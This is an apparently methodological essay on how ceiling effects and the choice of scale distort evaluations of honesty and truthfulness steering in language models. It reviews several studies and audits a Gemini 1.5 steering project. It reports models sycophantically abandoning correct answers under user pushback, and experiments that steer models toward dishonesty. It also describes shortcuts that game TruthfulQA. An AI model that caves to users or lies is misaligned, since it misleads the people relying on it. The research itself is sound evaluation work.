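Alpaca and Vicuna belong with the last of these, because their ranges overlap but neither contains the other. *Buy three but get only two*, a 2014 paper on the same problem, shows that when two models are each tested with and without an intervention, the smallest of the three effects is always open to more than one interpretation. Here the average gain is 27.6 points and the average gap between the models is 14.0. The interaction, which analysis of variance measures as half the difference between the gains, is the smallest effect at 5.1.

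If an intervention helps the older model and has exactly no effect on the tuned one, no rescaling that keeps different scores distinct can turn that zero into a gain. Wagenmakers and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, "borderline nonremovable", because the conclusion requires proof that an effect is zero, which is rarely possible with a test near its ceiling. They introduced the category partly to stop researchers from claiming an interaction just because one condition was too easy.

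Wagenmakers and colleagues examined all 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as impossible to remove by rescaling the outcome. They also showed made-up results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, and only four recognised that the interaction could be removed this way. There is no comparable survey of honesty interventions, but the claim that a method "works less well on tuned models" also describes an interaction.

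### Choosing a scale for a reason

Wagenmakers and colleagues reject treating log-odds as the true scale, even though log-odds have no upper limit and come with a well-tested family of models. They argue that other plausible scales are no less valuable just because two gains become equal in log-odds. A good statistical fit doesn't show that log-odds are the true scale either, because anyone can stretch θ and rewrite the formula to match, and the new version will predict every pass and failure just as well.

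Hofmann and colleagues found that item response estimates of ability from one benchmark predicted language models' ranks on another benchmark of the same skill better than plain accuracy did. This is a good reason to weight items by difficulty and discrimination. But ranks stay the same even if the scale is stretched unevenly, so the result cannot show that a shift of 0.5 represents the same gain at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

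The choice of scale should depend on what the researcher wants to know. Someone deploying a model may care about how many false statements reach users, which percentage points measure directly. A rise in honesty from 50% to 62.2% prevents about 122 lies in every 1,000 situations like those tested, and a rise from 97% to 98.2% prevents about 12. A ceiling in the model's behaviour doesn't make this measure wrong, because a model that rarely lies leaves few lies to prevent. The scale misleads only if someone infers from the smaller number that the intervention acts more weakly on the more honest model.

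For questions about mechanism, the scale should follow from how the intervention is supposed to work. Suppose a model checks its drafts and catches 40% of its lies wherever they occur. The natural measure is then the share of lies removed. The check raises one model's honesty rate from 50% to 70% and another's from 90% to 94%. In log-odds those gains are 0.85 and 0.55, so the check would look weaker on the second model even though it removes the same share of lies from both.

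Steering gives a better reason to use log-odds. A language model turns internal scores for possible next words into probabilities, and at the standard sampling setting the log-odds between two candidate words equal the difference between their scores. If a steering vector adds a fixed amount to that difference, it shifts the log-odds by the same amount at any baseline. We can rely on this only if the layers after the steering vector is added pass the change along unaltered and a single word decides the answer, and either condition may not hold for a press release of several paragraphs.

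Researchers can check a choice of scale within one model before using it to compare two models. They can group items by the model's baseline pass rate, measured in a separate run, and apply the intervention to each group. A roughly constant shift in log-odds across the groups supports using log-odds, while a constant share of errors removed supports using that share as the scale. Groups close to the ceiling will be too noisy to help with the choice.

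When theory doesn't settle which scale to use, two remedies from Wagenmakers and colleagues apply. One is to analyse the results on several plausible scales and trust a pattern more if it appears on all of them. The other is to match baselines, for instance by raising the pressure to lie on the tuned model until it passes as often as the older one. If both then start at 50% and one reaches 70% while the other reaches 55%, the first gain is larger on every scale. But the two models now face different scenarios, and the intervention might work better in one set than in the other.

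### What ceilings do to ordinary regression

Psychologists and education researchers have long had to analyse tests on which many people get full marks. A common remedy is the Tobit model, also called censored regression, which the economist James Tobin introduced in 1958. It assumes that each person has a true score *y\** that the test cannot always record:

*y\** = *βx* + error

observed score = *y\** if *y\** is below the cap *c*, and *c* otherwise

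In the standard version, *x* describes the person or treatment, *β* is the effect to estimate, and the errors follow a normal distribution with constant spread. The model uses the likelihood of the exact value for each score below the cap, and the probability that the true score is *c* or higher for each score at the cap. McBee (2010), in *Modeling Outcomes With Floor or Ceiling Effects*, introduced the method to researchers who study gifted children, whose abilities often exceed the range of standard tests.

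Ordinary growth models can underestimate gains when scores hit a ceiling. In *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008) simulated scores for 200 people on five occasions, with a true average gain of 5.00, and repeated this 500 times. They then capped the scores. With the lowest cap, 43% of people had the maximum score by the last occasion, and an ordinary growth model put the gain at 4.16. With the highest cap, which affected 18%, the estimate was 4.75. The Tobit version of the model recovered 5.00 in each case. Dropping people who reached the cap, or treating their capped scores as missing, still gave biased results.

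In the same simulation's underlying data, a person's starting level was unrelated to later gains, but with the lowest cap, the ordinary model estimated a correlation of −0.60 between them. A researcher who plotted many language models' gains from an honesty intervention against their baselines could find a similar downward slope even if the intervention worked equally well on all of them.

Wang and colleagues also re-analysed real data from a memory study in which 608 adults tried four times to recall a list of 12 words. By the fourth attempt, 44% of those aged 19 to 39 had a perfect score, compared with 16% of those aged 60 and over. Ordinary analysis gave the youngest group the smallest average improvement, 3.57 words, against 3.87 for the middle group and 3.81 for the oldest. The Tobit model gave 4.30, 4.25 and 3.96, so the youngest group moved from last to first. This undermines the conclusion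 that younger adults learn less, but the youngest group's lead over the middle group is well within the margin of error, and unlike in the simulation, the true improvements are unknown.

A ceiling does not always distort results this much. Liu and Wang (2020), in *t-Test and ANOVA for data with ceiling and/or floor effects*, simulated comparisons between two groups. When both groups had the same spread, a t-test that ignored the ceiling had a false positive rate near the intended 5%. For a large true effect with 200 people in each group, ignoring the ceiling underestimated the standardised effect by 2.5% when the ceiling affected 10% of the comparison group, and by about 14% when it affected 30%. The bias is modest because the standardised effect is the difference between averages divided by the spread of scores, and the ceiling shrinks both.

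Unequal spread caused far more errors. Liu and Wang gave two groups the same true average, made one group's scores 1.5 times as variable, and applied a cap that affected a fifth of the less variable group. With 200 people per group, the ordinary t-test found a difference in 33% of trials, and discarding the capped scores raised this to 93%. Censored regression found one in 11%, still more than double the intended error rate, because it assumes equal spread. A method that corrected each group's average and spread separately gave 2.6%. An honesty intervention that made graded scores more variable without changing their true average could therefore look harmful, because the cap would cut off more of its high scores.

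Evidence from schools is also fairly reassuring about mild ceilings. Koedel and Betts (2010), in *Value Added to What?*, found that ceilings over a wide range of severity had little effect on estimates of how much individual teachers raise their students' test scores.

### Why Tobit models rarely suit pass/fail items

A Tobit model suits a test that measures accurately up to a cap and records anything higher as the cap. A score built from passes and failures, however, compresses differences well before it reaches the maximum. In the running example, the preference-tuned model moves from 97% to 98.2%, a shift of 0.5 in log-odds. Because neither score reaches 100%, a Tobit model would treat both as exact measurements and miss that compression, estimating a gain of 1.2 points just as ordinary regression would.

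Single items fit a Tobit model even less well. An item's result is 0 or 1, and a pass is not a truncated record of some larger number of passes. The model's usual assumption of normally distributed errors with constant spread also fails, because the random variation in a pass rate shrinks as the rate approaches 100%. It also needs a known cap at which scores pile up, but researchers can only estimate a test's effective ceiling, and scores scatter around it.

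Logistic regression, which models the log-odds of passing directly, is a better starting point for pass/fail items. So is an item response model with an upper limit when the test has known faults. Tobit models are still useful for graded scores with a hard maximum. For example, when a judge rates each answer's honesty from 1 to 10 and gives many tens, a Tobit model can treat those tens as "10 or better" if the judge would have distinguished among them on a longer scale.

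Wang and colleagues distinguish a ceiling, where a person could perform better than the test can measure, from an asymptote, where the person has reached the best performance they are capable of. A language model that already tells the whole truth in a given scenario cannot be more honest there, but a Tobit model would still extrapolate to a higher level of honesty.

If a model passes all 500 items both with and without an intervention, its log-odds are infinite in both runs, and no method can estimate the gain from the data alone. An item response program can still give a finite estimate if it starts from a prior assumption about how honest models tend to be, as the program used by Hofmann and colleagues does for ability. But the upper end of that estimate comes from the assumption, and replacing it with evidence requires harder items.

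## Testing whether the ceiling or the mechanism is to blame

Suppose a steering vector leaves a preference-tuned model's honesty score at 96% on a test whose effective ceiling is about 98%. The vector may be ineffective, or the score may have too little room to rise. These two explanations predict different results in six further tests.

| Test | If the ceiling hid a gain | If the intervention failed |
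|---|---|---|
| Run a positive control | The control barely raises the score either | The control raises the score on the same items |
| Steer toward dishonesty | The score falls a long way | The score holds until the text breaks down |
| Vary the strength | The score creeps up and levels off while the text stays fluent | No strength helps, and high ones ruin the text |
| Measure the margin between true and false answers | The margin grows even if no more answers are correct | The margin stays the same |
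| Split items by baseline difficulty | Hard items improve | Hard items do not improve |
| Repeat at each training stage | The gain shrinks as the baseline nears the ceiling | The gain shrinks while headroom remains |

Sometimes the baseline scores alone can rule out a ceiling effect. Da Silva and colleagues tested a method called DoLa on ten models. DoLa compares the probability that a model's last layer gives each possible next word with the probability from an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability rose in between. It is based on the idea that factual knowledge enters in the later layers. On the MC1 format of TruthfulQA, the ten models started between 23% and 44%, so each had room to gain more than 50 percentage points. DoLa raised the scores of two models, left five unchanged and lowered three.

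A ceiling can't explain that, and neither can preference tuning, since the ten models appear to be base models. Da Silva and colleagues found a more likely reason inside four of the models. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers started to rise at the same late layer, so a comparison with earlier layers did little to distinguish them.

### Running a positive control

In *Representation Tuning*, Ackerman (2024) ran what amounts to a positive control on Llama-2-13b-chat, a preference-tuned model that is now several generations old. He built an honesty vector from the model's activations on true and false statements and used it for both ordinary steering and representation tuning. Representation tuning trained the weights so that the activations lined up with the vector without steering, with a small added penalty for wrong answers.

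On simple facts, the untouched model already scored close to the limit, and even training improved its score only slightly. Ackerman then converted TruthfulQA questions about misconceptions and superstitions into two-option items, which were hard for the model. Steering had little effect on these items, but representation tuning improved the score significantly. The harder items therefore left room for improvement that steering, at the chosen settings, did not produce. The vector itself may have been sound, since representation tuning used it too, although the extra penalty could have contributed to the gain.

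A control can also be too easy. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction in the activations that predicts when a model will give in to a user who disputes a correct answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B switched to a wrong answer in 42% and 43% of such cases, so the behaviour was common enough to study. The researchers recorded activations just before the second answer and compared cases where the model gave in with cases where it held firm.

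In a pilot with 13 questions, the resulting direction, given one case of each kind, ranked them correctly 81% of the time. On questions left out of the calculation, that fell to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. With all the data, the best held-out figures were 58% for Qwen and 55% for Llama, below the 70% the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. In a positive control, the same procedure correctly separated prompts that contained an objection from prompts that did not every time.

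The procedure could recognise prompts that contained an objection, so it was not broken. But those prompts are longer and have a different format, which makes them far easier to recognise than an approaching change of mind, so this success doesn't show that the procedure would find a faint direction. Aamir and Bin Adil also did not steer either model, so they tested whether a direction could be found at this position, not whether steering along it would work.

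If a control also fails to raise the score, the test may lack room for improvement, or the control may not work on this model. An honesty prompt that helped an older model is a poor control for a newer one until someone has shown that it raises the newer model's score on at least one test.

### Steering toward dishonesty

A model that scores 96% can fall much further than it can rise. If the vector acts on honesty, subtracting it should make the model lie more.

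Ackerman's results show this asymmetry. He put 20 morally awkward questions to Llama-2-13b-chat and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether the steered or unsteered answer was more honest. With steering toward honesty, the steered answer was judged more honest on 60% of the questions and less honest on 20%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.08). With steering toward dishonesty, it was judged more honest on 5% and less honest on 80% (p = 0.0005). Results were similar with GPT-4 as the judge. However, the observed gain from steering toward honesty was not zero, and a sample of 20 questions could easily miss a real gain of that size.

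Lowering a model's honesty score with an intervention does not prove that a similar intervention could raise it. Many kinds of damage can make a model say more false things and so score as more dishonest, but to become more honest it has to retrieve the truth and then state it. In an earlier forum version of *Representation Tuning*, also by Ackerman, stronger steering toward dishonesty made the model call claims "False" more often. A model that calls every claim false scores 50% on a balanced set, and the drop from 96% would look like a large increase in lying.

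The difference between the two directions can also come from the random seed of a single training run. Across 500 runs of the steering method *AntiPaSTO* on several models, Clark found that only 8% of questions were consistently harder to move in the same direction across seeds. The Qwen3 models were an exception, moving more easily toward dishonesty overall. Researchers who train a steering method therefore need to run several seeds before interpreting an asymmetry.

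An attempt to lower the honesty score is easier to interpret when it fails than when it succeeds. If the text stays fluent and the score stays at 96%, a ceiling effect cannot explain the lack of change, because the score had plenty of room to fall.

### Varying the strength

A vector can fail because the researcher added too little of it. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors, which are meant to compress a set of worked examples into one vector with the same effect as showing them. With default settings, the vectors recovered at least 90% of five-example accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching over the vector's strength and the number of attention heads used to build it raised that to 52%. A researcher who tested only the defaults would have wrongly blamed the mechanism for many of the failures.

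Ackerman's null result is open to the same doubt. He chose the layers and strengths using simple facts, where the model had little room to improve, which is a poor way to find the best settings for hard questions. The forum version, which built its vector differently, reports that representation tuning did about as well on TruthfulQA as steering at its best layer and strength. The later paper's finding that steering had little effect may therefore be due more to the settings than to steering itself.

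Intervention strength needs a common unit because the same multiplier can have a small effect on one model and a large effect on another. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured each intervention's side effect as the change in the model's next-word predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences. They then compared directions at an equal side effect, so that none could score better just by disturbing the model more. The same measure can help interpret null results. If a vector has already changed predictions on neutral text a great deal without changing honesty, a larger multiplier is unlikely to help.

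In a search over strengths, the best of thirty settings will usually look better than the baseline by luck, so the researcher should choose the setting on one set of items and report the score on another. A search that finds no improvement rules one out only at the layers and strengths it covered.

### Measuring margins

A multiple-choice score records only whether the true answer came out ahead. The margin records by how much:

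margin = log Pr(true answer) − log Pr(most likely false answer)

Suppose a model has a margin of at least 1 on every item it gets right. A vector that adds 0.5 to every margin doesn't change the score on those items, but it does raise the average margin. If neither the score nor the average margin changes, a ceiling is a much less likely explanation, because margins in log-odds have no upper limit.

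Sadeghi and Becker used this measure for truthfulness on three tuned models, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They compared many directions, from the plain difference between average activations on true and false answers to directions optimized to detect truth. The best detectors ranked a true answer above a false one at least 96% of the time, but as steering vectors they moved the margin only 21% to 64% as much as the plain difference did at the same level of side effects. A team that steers with its best lie-detecting probe could therefore see little effect in a model that responds well to a different vector.

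The probes used as detectors also hit a ceiling. When Sadeghi and Becker applied a probe from one model to another, it appeared to keep 81% to 91% of its above-chance performance. Because the original probes were nearly perfect, the researchers recalculated on a scale with no upper limit, and the share fell to between 65% and 79%.

Margins are only as reliable as the answers used to compute them, and single-letter answers are a known source of error. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, steered the final versions of three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) toward and away from sycophancy. Before steering, the models had about an 80% chance of choosing the option that agreed with the user on two-option questions. At the selected layers, steering away from sycophancy lowered the log-odds of that option by 1.33, 0.76 and 0.93, while steering toward sycophancy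 raised them by at most 0.10.

The researchers traced this to the answer letters, although it looks like a ceiling that persists even in log-odds. Strong steering made the models lean toward "Agree", which was usually option A, even when the sycophantic answer was "Disagree".

A steering vector that only changes a model's preference for an answer letter can produce what looks like a ceiling effect. Suppose a model gives the sycophantic option a probability of 83% on every item, and that option is A on half the items and B on the other half. A vector then raises the log-odds of the letter A by 2 and has no effect on sycophancy. The probability of the sycophantic option rises to 97% on the first half and falls to 40% on the second. The average drops to 69%, a fall of 0.8 in log-odds. A push toward B gives the same fall, so sycophancy appears to go down whichever way the researcher steers.

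Averaging the change in each item's log-odds removes the illusion, because a change of +2 on half the items cancels a change of −2 on the other half. This works only if the option letters are balanced and the wording of the options doesn't correlate with them.

Steering toward sycophancy had seemed useless when the models answered with letters, but it worked on written answers in two of the three models. Yang and colleagues gave the same models 20 open-ended prompts and had a judge model score sycophancy from 0 to 100. Steering at the selected layers raised the score from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 for OLMo 3.

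Conversely, a margin can grow on hundreds of items without changing anything a user would read. A larger margin therefore shows that the intervention changes the model's preferences between answers, but not whether it makes the model more honest in use.

### Splitting items by baseline difficulty

A model can average 96% and still usually fail a particular group of items. Those items have room to improve, so their scores should rise if the intervention works and the ceiling is masking its effect. If their scores don't change, the high overall average does not explain why no gain appeared.

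The researcher has to sort the items using a separate baseline run. If each of 500 items has an 80% chance of passing, about 100 will fail in any one run, and about 80 of those will pass on a second run with no intervention. A researcher who used the same baseline run to sort the items and to measure the gain would therefore see the pass rate on "hard" items rise from 0% to about 80%, even if the intervention did nothing.

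Sadeghi and Becker's work on PopQA, a set of factual questions, shows how strongly the starting point matters. They steered models toward admitting ignorance and sorted wrong answers by how often the model repeated them in five further attempts. They called an error uncertain if the model repeated it at most twice, and confident if at least four times. The table gives the rise, in percentage points, in how often the model declined to guess.

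| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen | 30 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma | 18 | 2 | 1 |

The steering clearly had more effect than a random vector with the same side effect. But stronger random vectors also shifted uncertain errors far more than confident ones, because almost any perturbation will change an answer that the model barely prefers. If a vector improves only uncertain items, that is therefore weak evidence that it acts on honesty, unless it beats a random vector on the same items.

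Confident errors raise a different problem, since many of them may be honest mistakes that an honesty intervention has no reason to change.

### Repeating the test at each training stage

Researchers can apply the same intervention to checkpoints from each stage of training, before and after preference tuning. If a ceiling causes the gain to shrink, the baseline should rise as the gain shrinks, and harder items should restore the gain. If the gain disappears while the baseline stays low, that suggests training changed how the model responds to the intervention.

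Clark's *AntiPaSTO* results come closest to this test for honesty steering. The items are everyday dilemmas with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to report a colleague who misuses company resources. The model's position is its log-odds of "yes" over "no", and a flip is a change of sign, from yes to no or the reverse. The index combines three counts:

net flips = intended flips − reverse flips (or zero, if that is negative)

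precision = net flips / (net flips + flips on unrelated control questions)

recall = net flips / number of honesty items

The Steering F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with a penalty for weak shifts. The table shows this score for OLMo-3-7B on a scale of 0 to 100, along with the raw flip rates and the score for prompting the model to be honest or dishonest.

| Stage | Steering F1 | Intended flips | Reverse flips | Flips on control questions | Prompting F1 |
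|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0 |
| Chat: supervised fine-tuning | 1.8 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 24.1% | 10.8 |
| Chat: DPO | 0.6 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 9.5% | 0.0 |
| Chat: final Instruct model | 0.3 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 20.6% | 0.0 |
| Reasoning: supervised fine-tuning | 4.2 | 9.6% | 0.5% | 12.3% | 0.0 |
| Reasoning: DPO | 1.2 | 3.6% | 1.0% | 9.2% | 0.0 |
| Reasoning: final Think model | 6.4 | 14.5% | 0.8% | 22.5% | 0.0 |

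A metric that counts flips depends on the model's initial confidence. A log-odds shift of 0.5 flips an answer at −0.2 by moving it to +0.3, but only moves an answer at −2 to −1.5, which is not a flip. If preference tuning makes answers more extreme in either direction, a vector with the same effect on the log-odds will flip fewer of them. The index can therefore fall without a ceiling on honesty or any weakening of the vector.

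Clark corrects for confidence by weighting each flip by the size of the original log-odds divided by σ, presumably the standard deviation of the log-odds within that group of items. This gives harder flips more weight, so a flip from −2 counts ten times as much as a flip from −0.2. A large shift that stops short of zero still counts for nothing.

The weighted flip rate may even exaggerate a decline. Suppose the baseline log-odds are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and steering adds 0.5. The answers between −0.5 and 0 flip, 12.5% of the total. If training doubles every log-odds, the same shift flips only 6.25%. The flipped answers are as close to zero as before, but σ has doubled, so each one carries half the weight. The raw rate therefore halves, while the weighted rate falls to a quarter of its original value. In the chat branch, the raw rate of intended flips fell by about half, from 5.3% to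 2.5%, while the weighted rate fell from 1.0% to 0.2%. Either more confident answers or a weaker vector could produce that pattern. Measuring the average shift in log-odds at each stage would distinguish these explanations.

A ceiling effect alone does not explain these results well. The base model scored zero, and nothing suggests that it was already too honest to improve. Clark guesses that it follows instructions poorly. In the reasoning branch, the score fell after DPO and then rose above its starting point, so any ceiling created by DPO would have to disappear in the next stage. The dilemmas also leave room for honesty to rise or fall. In the final Think model, the average log-odds of the honest choice was 0.0 without steering, and steering moved it to +0.6 and −0.2.

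The prompting scores complicate the case for a failure specific to steering. In the chat branch, prompting beat steering after supervised fine-tuning but collapsed after DPO, producing more reverse flips (7.4%) than intended ones (3.3%). Two very different methods weakened at the same stage, which suggests a general change in how the model answers these dilemmas. Clark hypothesizes that safety training in the chat branch adds filters near the output that block unwanted personas, while training on reasoning leaves the internal structure flexible. No experiment in the paper tests for such filters.

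It is also unclear how much of the effect concerns honesty. In the Think model, the upward push that added 0.6 to the honest choice also added 0.6 to the correct answer on mathematics questions and 1.2 to one side of arbitrary choices such as a favourite colour. The stage that seems easiest to steer towards honesty may be the one where any choice is easiest to shift. Even the order of the stages is uncertain, given how much results vary between seeds.

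### Other evidence on training and steerability

Dierking and colleagues provide a clearer case of lost steerability, though they steered with prompts instead of vectors. They trained models toward one side of a cultural disagreement, and the models soon chose that side by default on nearly every question. This left almost the whole scale available for a prompt to shift answers toward the other side, but such prompts still lost their effect. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced steerability further in both RLHF and DPO.

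In most failures, the model had also lost the ability to recognise which answer fit the given view, so it wasn't simply recognising the answer and refusing to give it. The researchers therefore trained Llama-3.1 models whose steerability had fallen to almost nothing, teaching them only to recognise which answer fits which view. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained preference. Because the training restored steerability on the same kind of question, the result is strong evidence against a ceiling. It is weaker evidence that lost recognition caused the problem, because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording and the training may have improved steering directly.

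Multiple-choice items overstated the loss at some points in training, because some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words. Supervised fine-tuning produced the same decline as the preference methods, so one-sided training of any sort seems to be enough to cause it. Comparing a base model with a finished one therefore cannot show which stage caused the decline.

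Da Silva and colleagues made this kind of comparison and got opposite results from two similar methods. Function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models than in base models, while task vectors, which replace a layer's activations with those from a prompt full of examples, worked worse. The claim that post-training makes models harder to steer is therefore too broad.

Yang and colleagues measured how much room for improvement preference tuning leaves by counting how often models abandoned a correct answer after a user objected. The rate went from 53.4% after supervised fine-tuning to 48.0% after preference tuning in SmolLM3, from 60.5% to 63.8% in OLMo 3, and from 50.9% to 45.1% in Tülu 3. All three models still gave way about half the time or more, so if an intervention against this behaviour worked before preference tuning but not after, a ceiling would be an unlikely reason.

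None of these studies ran all six tests across the stages of preference tuning. Clark tested the stages in both directions, but counted flips at only one intervention strength. Yang and colleagues tested both directions at several strengths and measured log-odds, but they steered only the base and final models, and the behavior they steered was sycophancy. Sadeghi and Becker measured margins for truthfulness, but only in finished models.

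The missing study would need little compute. The OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints are public, and Yang and colleagues' sweep over every layer and six strengths took 20 to 24 hours on one GPU for each of the larger models. Someone could rerun the sweep on the supervised and DPO checkpoints with honesty items, extract a new vector at each stage, swap the order of the options, and include an honesty prompt that has already worked on the same checkpoint.

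## A worked audit: truthfulness steering on Gemini 1.5

In 2024, a Google DeepMind team that included Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja trained steering vectors to make Gemini 1.5 more truthful. On TruthfulQA, the vectors beat prompting with many examples on the first version of the model but apparently not on the second. The team therefore ended the project and called the result "largely negative". Both versions are long out of date, but the team published enough numbers to check the result against the six explanations of a null result.

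### What the team did

The training method comes from Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*. A simple steering vector is a difference between average activations, but this one starts at zero and improves by gradient descent. Each training question has a target answer *T* and an opposite answer *O*. At each step the program picks *d* = +1 or −1 at random, adds *d* times the vector *v* to the activations of one layer, and computes:

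loss = −log σ(*dβ* [log Pr(*T* with *dv*) / Pr(*T*) − log Pr(*O* with *dv*) / Pr(*O*)])

Here σ is the logistic function and *β* controls how far the steered model may move from the original. Lowering the loss makes *T* more likely relative to *O* when the vector is added, and less likely when it is subtracted. This is the DPO objective, optimized over a vector instead of the model's weights.

Cao and colleagues trained on full written answers because vectors built from option letters often failed to control the text that followed. The Gemini team went back to multiple-choice answers, using TruthfulQA's MC1 format. They split the questions into 256 for training, 256 for validation and 304 for testing.

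Two comparison methods used the same 256 training questions. One put all the questions and their answers in the prompt, and the other fine-tuned the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small addition to the model's weights. The first-version scores below are for Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini 1.5 models. The vector and LoRA scores are the baseline plus the reported gains. The log-odds for the second version assume that every method started from 75%.

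| Method | First version | Change in log-odds | Second version | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.6% | | 75% | |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 0.2 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Steering vector | about 91% | 1.2 | 92.6% | 1.4 |
| LoRA | about 92% | 1.4 | at least 95% | at least 1.8 |

The vector still worked on this test, removing about 63% of the errors on the first version and 70% on the second. The unsteered model got a quarter of the questions wrong, so it had room to improve, and a ceiling effect did not hide the vector's gain.

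The team attributed the change to improvements in prompting, the alternative to steering. It found both sizes of the second version much better at following instructions and at learning from many examples. An internal client at Google, who had strongly preferred steered models to prompted ones, now strongly preferred the prompted ones.

The second version is probably the pair of models that Google announced in September 2024 in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024). The notice also mentions better instruction following but doesn't describe how Google changed the training, so we can't tell from this case whether preference tuning was responsible.

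### Which model and which questions

The second-version scores may come from two different models. The team does not say whether the 92.6% and the 95% are for Flash or Pro, the larger model. The 75% baseline suggests Flash, because the team elsewhere reports 74.5% for the second version of Flash and notes that only Pro's unsteered score had risen. But the many-example results it plots are for Pro, whose score rose from about 83% with no examples to over 95% with 256.

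So the comparison that ended the project may have been between a vector on the smaller model and a prompt on the larger one. If it was, the prompt's advantage disappears, because going from 83% to 95% removes 71% of the errors and adds 1.4 to the log-odds, almost the same as the vector's gain on Flash. If both scores came from Flash, the prompt removed 80% of the errors and did better than the vector.

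The same doubt applies to the claim that prompting improved between versions. The 4-point gain on the first version was on Flash, and the team did not keep full many-example results for that version. The team may well be right that both sizes had become better at learning from examples, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this for either size.

The scores may also come from different questions. The Pro curve shows accuracy on the 304 test questions. The vector's 92.6% suggests a validation score, because it equals 237 correct answers out of 256, and no whole number out of 304 rounds to it. Validation scores tend to overstate a trained method's accuracy. The team chose each LoRA checkpoint by its validation loss and tuned the vector's strength and learning rate extensively, presumably on the same questions. A prompt made of all 256 examples has fewer settings to tune.

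### A difference of six questions

Suppose, in the team's favour, that both methods ran on the same model and the same 256 questions. The prompt then produced 243 correct answers and the vector 237. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 2.4-point gap has a standard error of 2.1 points, so it is only about 1.1 standard errors. Reliably distinguishing 92.6% from 95% with independent samples would take roughly 1,600 questions per method, twice as many as TruthfulQA contains.

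However, the two methods answered the same questions, so their results are not independent, and the comparison depends on the questions where only one of them was right. The vector got 19 wrong and the prompt 13, but the published totals don't show how many of these errors were on the same questions. If the prompt's 13 errors were all among the vector's 19, the prompt was right and the vector wrong on six questions, the reverse never happened, and the difference is significant (p = 0.03). If the errors did not overlap at all, the prompt alone was right on 19 questions and the vector alone on 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

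*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) does report such counts. It tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without a trained adapter that adjusts the model's word probabilities. On written answers to all 817 questions, the model did better with the adapter on 72 and worse on 88 (p = 0.23). Sun estimates that even with the full set, a true difference must be at least 4.8 points, twice the gap between the Gemini methods, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

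A ceiling could explain one null result in the Gemini study. On the first version, adding the vector to a model already fine-tuned with LoRA raised the score by 1.5 points, with a standard error of 1.7. On the second version, the combination brought no gain, but LoRA alone missed at most 13 validation questions, so even a better combination would have had little room to raise the score. Some of those 13 may also have had no fair answer. When the team inspected 256 MC1 questions, it found 19 that depended on an unstated date, such as when the most recent pandemic occurred, and judged that the answers to about 15 could plausibly change.

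### Evidence that a ceiling cannot explain

The team also had Flash answer TruthfulQA questions in its own words. On the first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the steered answer over the unsteered one 56.6% of the time, which was statistically significant. On the second version, the vectors made written answers slightly worse. The team confirmed this by rating every pair itself without knowing which answer was steered, but it gives no figures.

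A ceiling can hide an improvement, but it doesn't turn one into a loss unless the model's written answers were already nearly all true, so that any disturbance could only do harm. That is unlikely for a model that picks the wrong option on a quarter of the same test.

It is less certain how much the written answers deteriorated between versions, because only one judge model measured the earlier gain. In Sun's tests, the same adapter scored 1 point above the untouched model with one judge, 3 points below it when that judge received different instructions, and 21 points below it with another judge. The vector may therefore never have improved Gemini's written answers much. Even so, the second version would still show a large multiple-choice gain and a slight loss in the written answers a user would read.

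Another apparent success came from an error in the data. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, and on one part of it the first-version vector raised the score from 25% to 56%. The team took this as evidence that its truthfulness gains carried over to other tests, but later discovered that the labels were reversed. If every label in that part was wrong, the real scores were 75% before steering and 44% after, so the vector lowered the score by 31 points. The 25% baseline was a warning sign, since guessing between two verdicts would score about 50%.

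Even with correct labels, HaluEval would have been weak evidence. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that the made-up answers in its question-answering part average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. A vector that made a model less likely to accept long answers would therefore appear to reduce hallucination.

### What the vector may have learned

TruthfulQA has a similar weakness. Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the questions hidden, which is higher than either version of Flash scored without help. The rules discard options that imply one another and pick the odd one out.

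*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, argues that models were probably not exploiting such shortcuts, but its evidence comes from models that answered the test without preparation. The Gemini methods all had 256 correct answers to learn from.

Later, in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on half of the revised two-option TruthfulQA, showing it the answers but no questions. The model picked the true answer 83% of the time on the other half.

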